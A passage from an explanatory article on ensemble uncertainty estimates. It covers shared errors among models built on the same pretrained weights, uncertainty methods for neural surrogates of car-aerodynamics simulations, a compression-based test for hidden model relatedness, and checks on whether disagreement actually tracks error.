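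If ensemble members share a frozen network that represents two answers identically, each member's output layer must give both answers the same score. When one answer is good and the other bad, none of the output layers can score both correctly, and they may all agree on the wrong score. Adapters can change the internal representation, so members with different adapters can differ in which answers they can tell apart. But these members still start from the same pretrained weights and can inherit the same errors.

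### Engineering simulations

Engineers also use neural networks in place of slow physical simulations, for example to predict the air pressure around a new car. They need to know when to trust the network and when to run the full simulation. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) compared three uncertainty estimates for this purpose and implemented them in PhysicsNeMo, an NVIDIA software library. They used large industrial datasets on car aerodynamics, aircraft wings and crashes, but didn't study decisions made with the estimates in practice.

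The three estimates came from a deep ensemble, dropout with learned rates, and a Gaussian process whose uncertainty depends on how far an input's internal representation lies from reference points chosen during training. None guarantees higher uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. The ensemble's members may all make the same error, as the graph networks did, and the Gaussian process's uncertainty doesn't rise if the network represents an unfamiliar shape like a familiar one.

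The simulations contain no randomness, so all of the network's error comes from what it has not learned or cannot represent. On the car data, all three methods, including dropout, which uses a single network, generally gave higher uncertainty where errors were larger. The best method depended on the dataset and the measure of success. Tangsali and colleagues conclude that engineers should choose a method to suit the decision they have to make.

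Engineering decisions often depend on a total, such as the drag on the whole car, rather than the pressure at one point. The uncertainty of the total depends on how the errors at different points are correlated. If the errors at 100 points each have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 10 when they are independent and 100 when they are identical. The uncertainty at each point is the same in both cases, so an engineer needs joint predictions. A deep ensemble provides them because each member predicts the pressure everywhere. The engineer can compute the drag for each member and compare the results.

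### Checking an ensemble before relying on it

An engineer can start by recording what the ensemble's members share, including starting weights, pretraining, training data, any teachers and reinforcement learning targets. Five differently named models may have the same weights, and five fine-tuned models may come from the same pretrained model. Members can share training data and still form a useful ensemble, as they do in deep ensembles, but they can then all learn the same error from that data.

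Companies don't always disclose this information. Comparing errors on questions with known answers can reveal a hidden connection, as it did for the Google and Writer models. Tieman and Markou propose a test that needs no known answers. They compress texts by two models separately and together, and compute

distance = (size together − smaller separate size) / larger separate size.

If each text compresses to 1,000 bytes and the two together to 1,400, the distance is 0.4. A shorter distance means the texts share more patterns. After corrections for character frequency, similarity of meaning and model accuracy, pairs of models whose texts were farther apart shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks. The average rank correlation in Tieman and Markou's results was only −0.22, so the distance is weak evidence about any particular pair. The test may help in choosing which models to examine more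 closely, but it cannot establish that two models are independent.

The next check is whether disagreement rises on inputs that the members are known not to have learned. Tangsali and colleagues trained on cars with one rear shape and tested on two others. An engineer can do the same by leaving a category out of the training data. Nobody outside the company knows exactly what a commercial language model was trained on, but questions about events after its release are a reasonable substitute. The Colombian test included a question about a 2024 court ruling that was apparently too recent for the models. Only one of the 15 answered it correctly, fewer than the three or four that random guessing would produce on average. One question proves little, but a set of them would show whether models disagree on such questions or converge on the same wrong answer.

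Disagreement also has to be compared with error on cases whose answers are known. Three figures are useful:

1. The error rate when all members agree. An engineer who knew that nearly half of GPT-4.1's most consistent answers on GPQA were wrong would not accept such answers automatically.
2. The correlation between members' errors, which gives the effective size. If five members have a correlation of 0.6, they are worth about 1.5 independent ones.
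3. For numerical predictions, the share of the members' average squared error that appears as disagreement. If that error is 10 and the disagreement is 1, the earlier formula from Krogh and Vedelsby gives the ensemble's average prediction a squared error of 9, and nine tenths of the members' error is invisible in their spread.

The known answers should come from measurements or from people who have checked them. If another language model supplies them from its own knowledge, the errors it shares with the ensemble members will count as correct answers. The cases should also resemble those the system will handle in use, because a threshold that works on familiar inputs can fail on unfamiliar ones, where the warning matters most.

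Distillation, discussion between models, and any other step that makes members learn from each other can change disagreement and error by very different amounts, so both need to be measured again afterwards on the same inputs. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's main experiment, five instances answered Fermi questions as a team. The middle half of their answers typically spanned 0.211 powers of ten before they discussed them and 0.014 afterwards, while the team's average error only fell from 2.25 powers of ten to 2.23. If an engineer had sent a question to a person whenever the span exceeded 0.1, a typical question would have been sent before the discussion but not after it.
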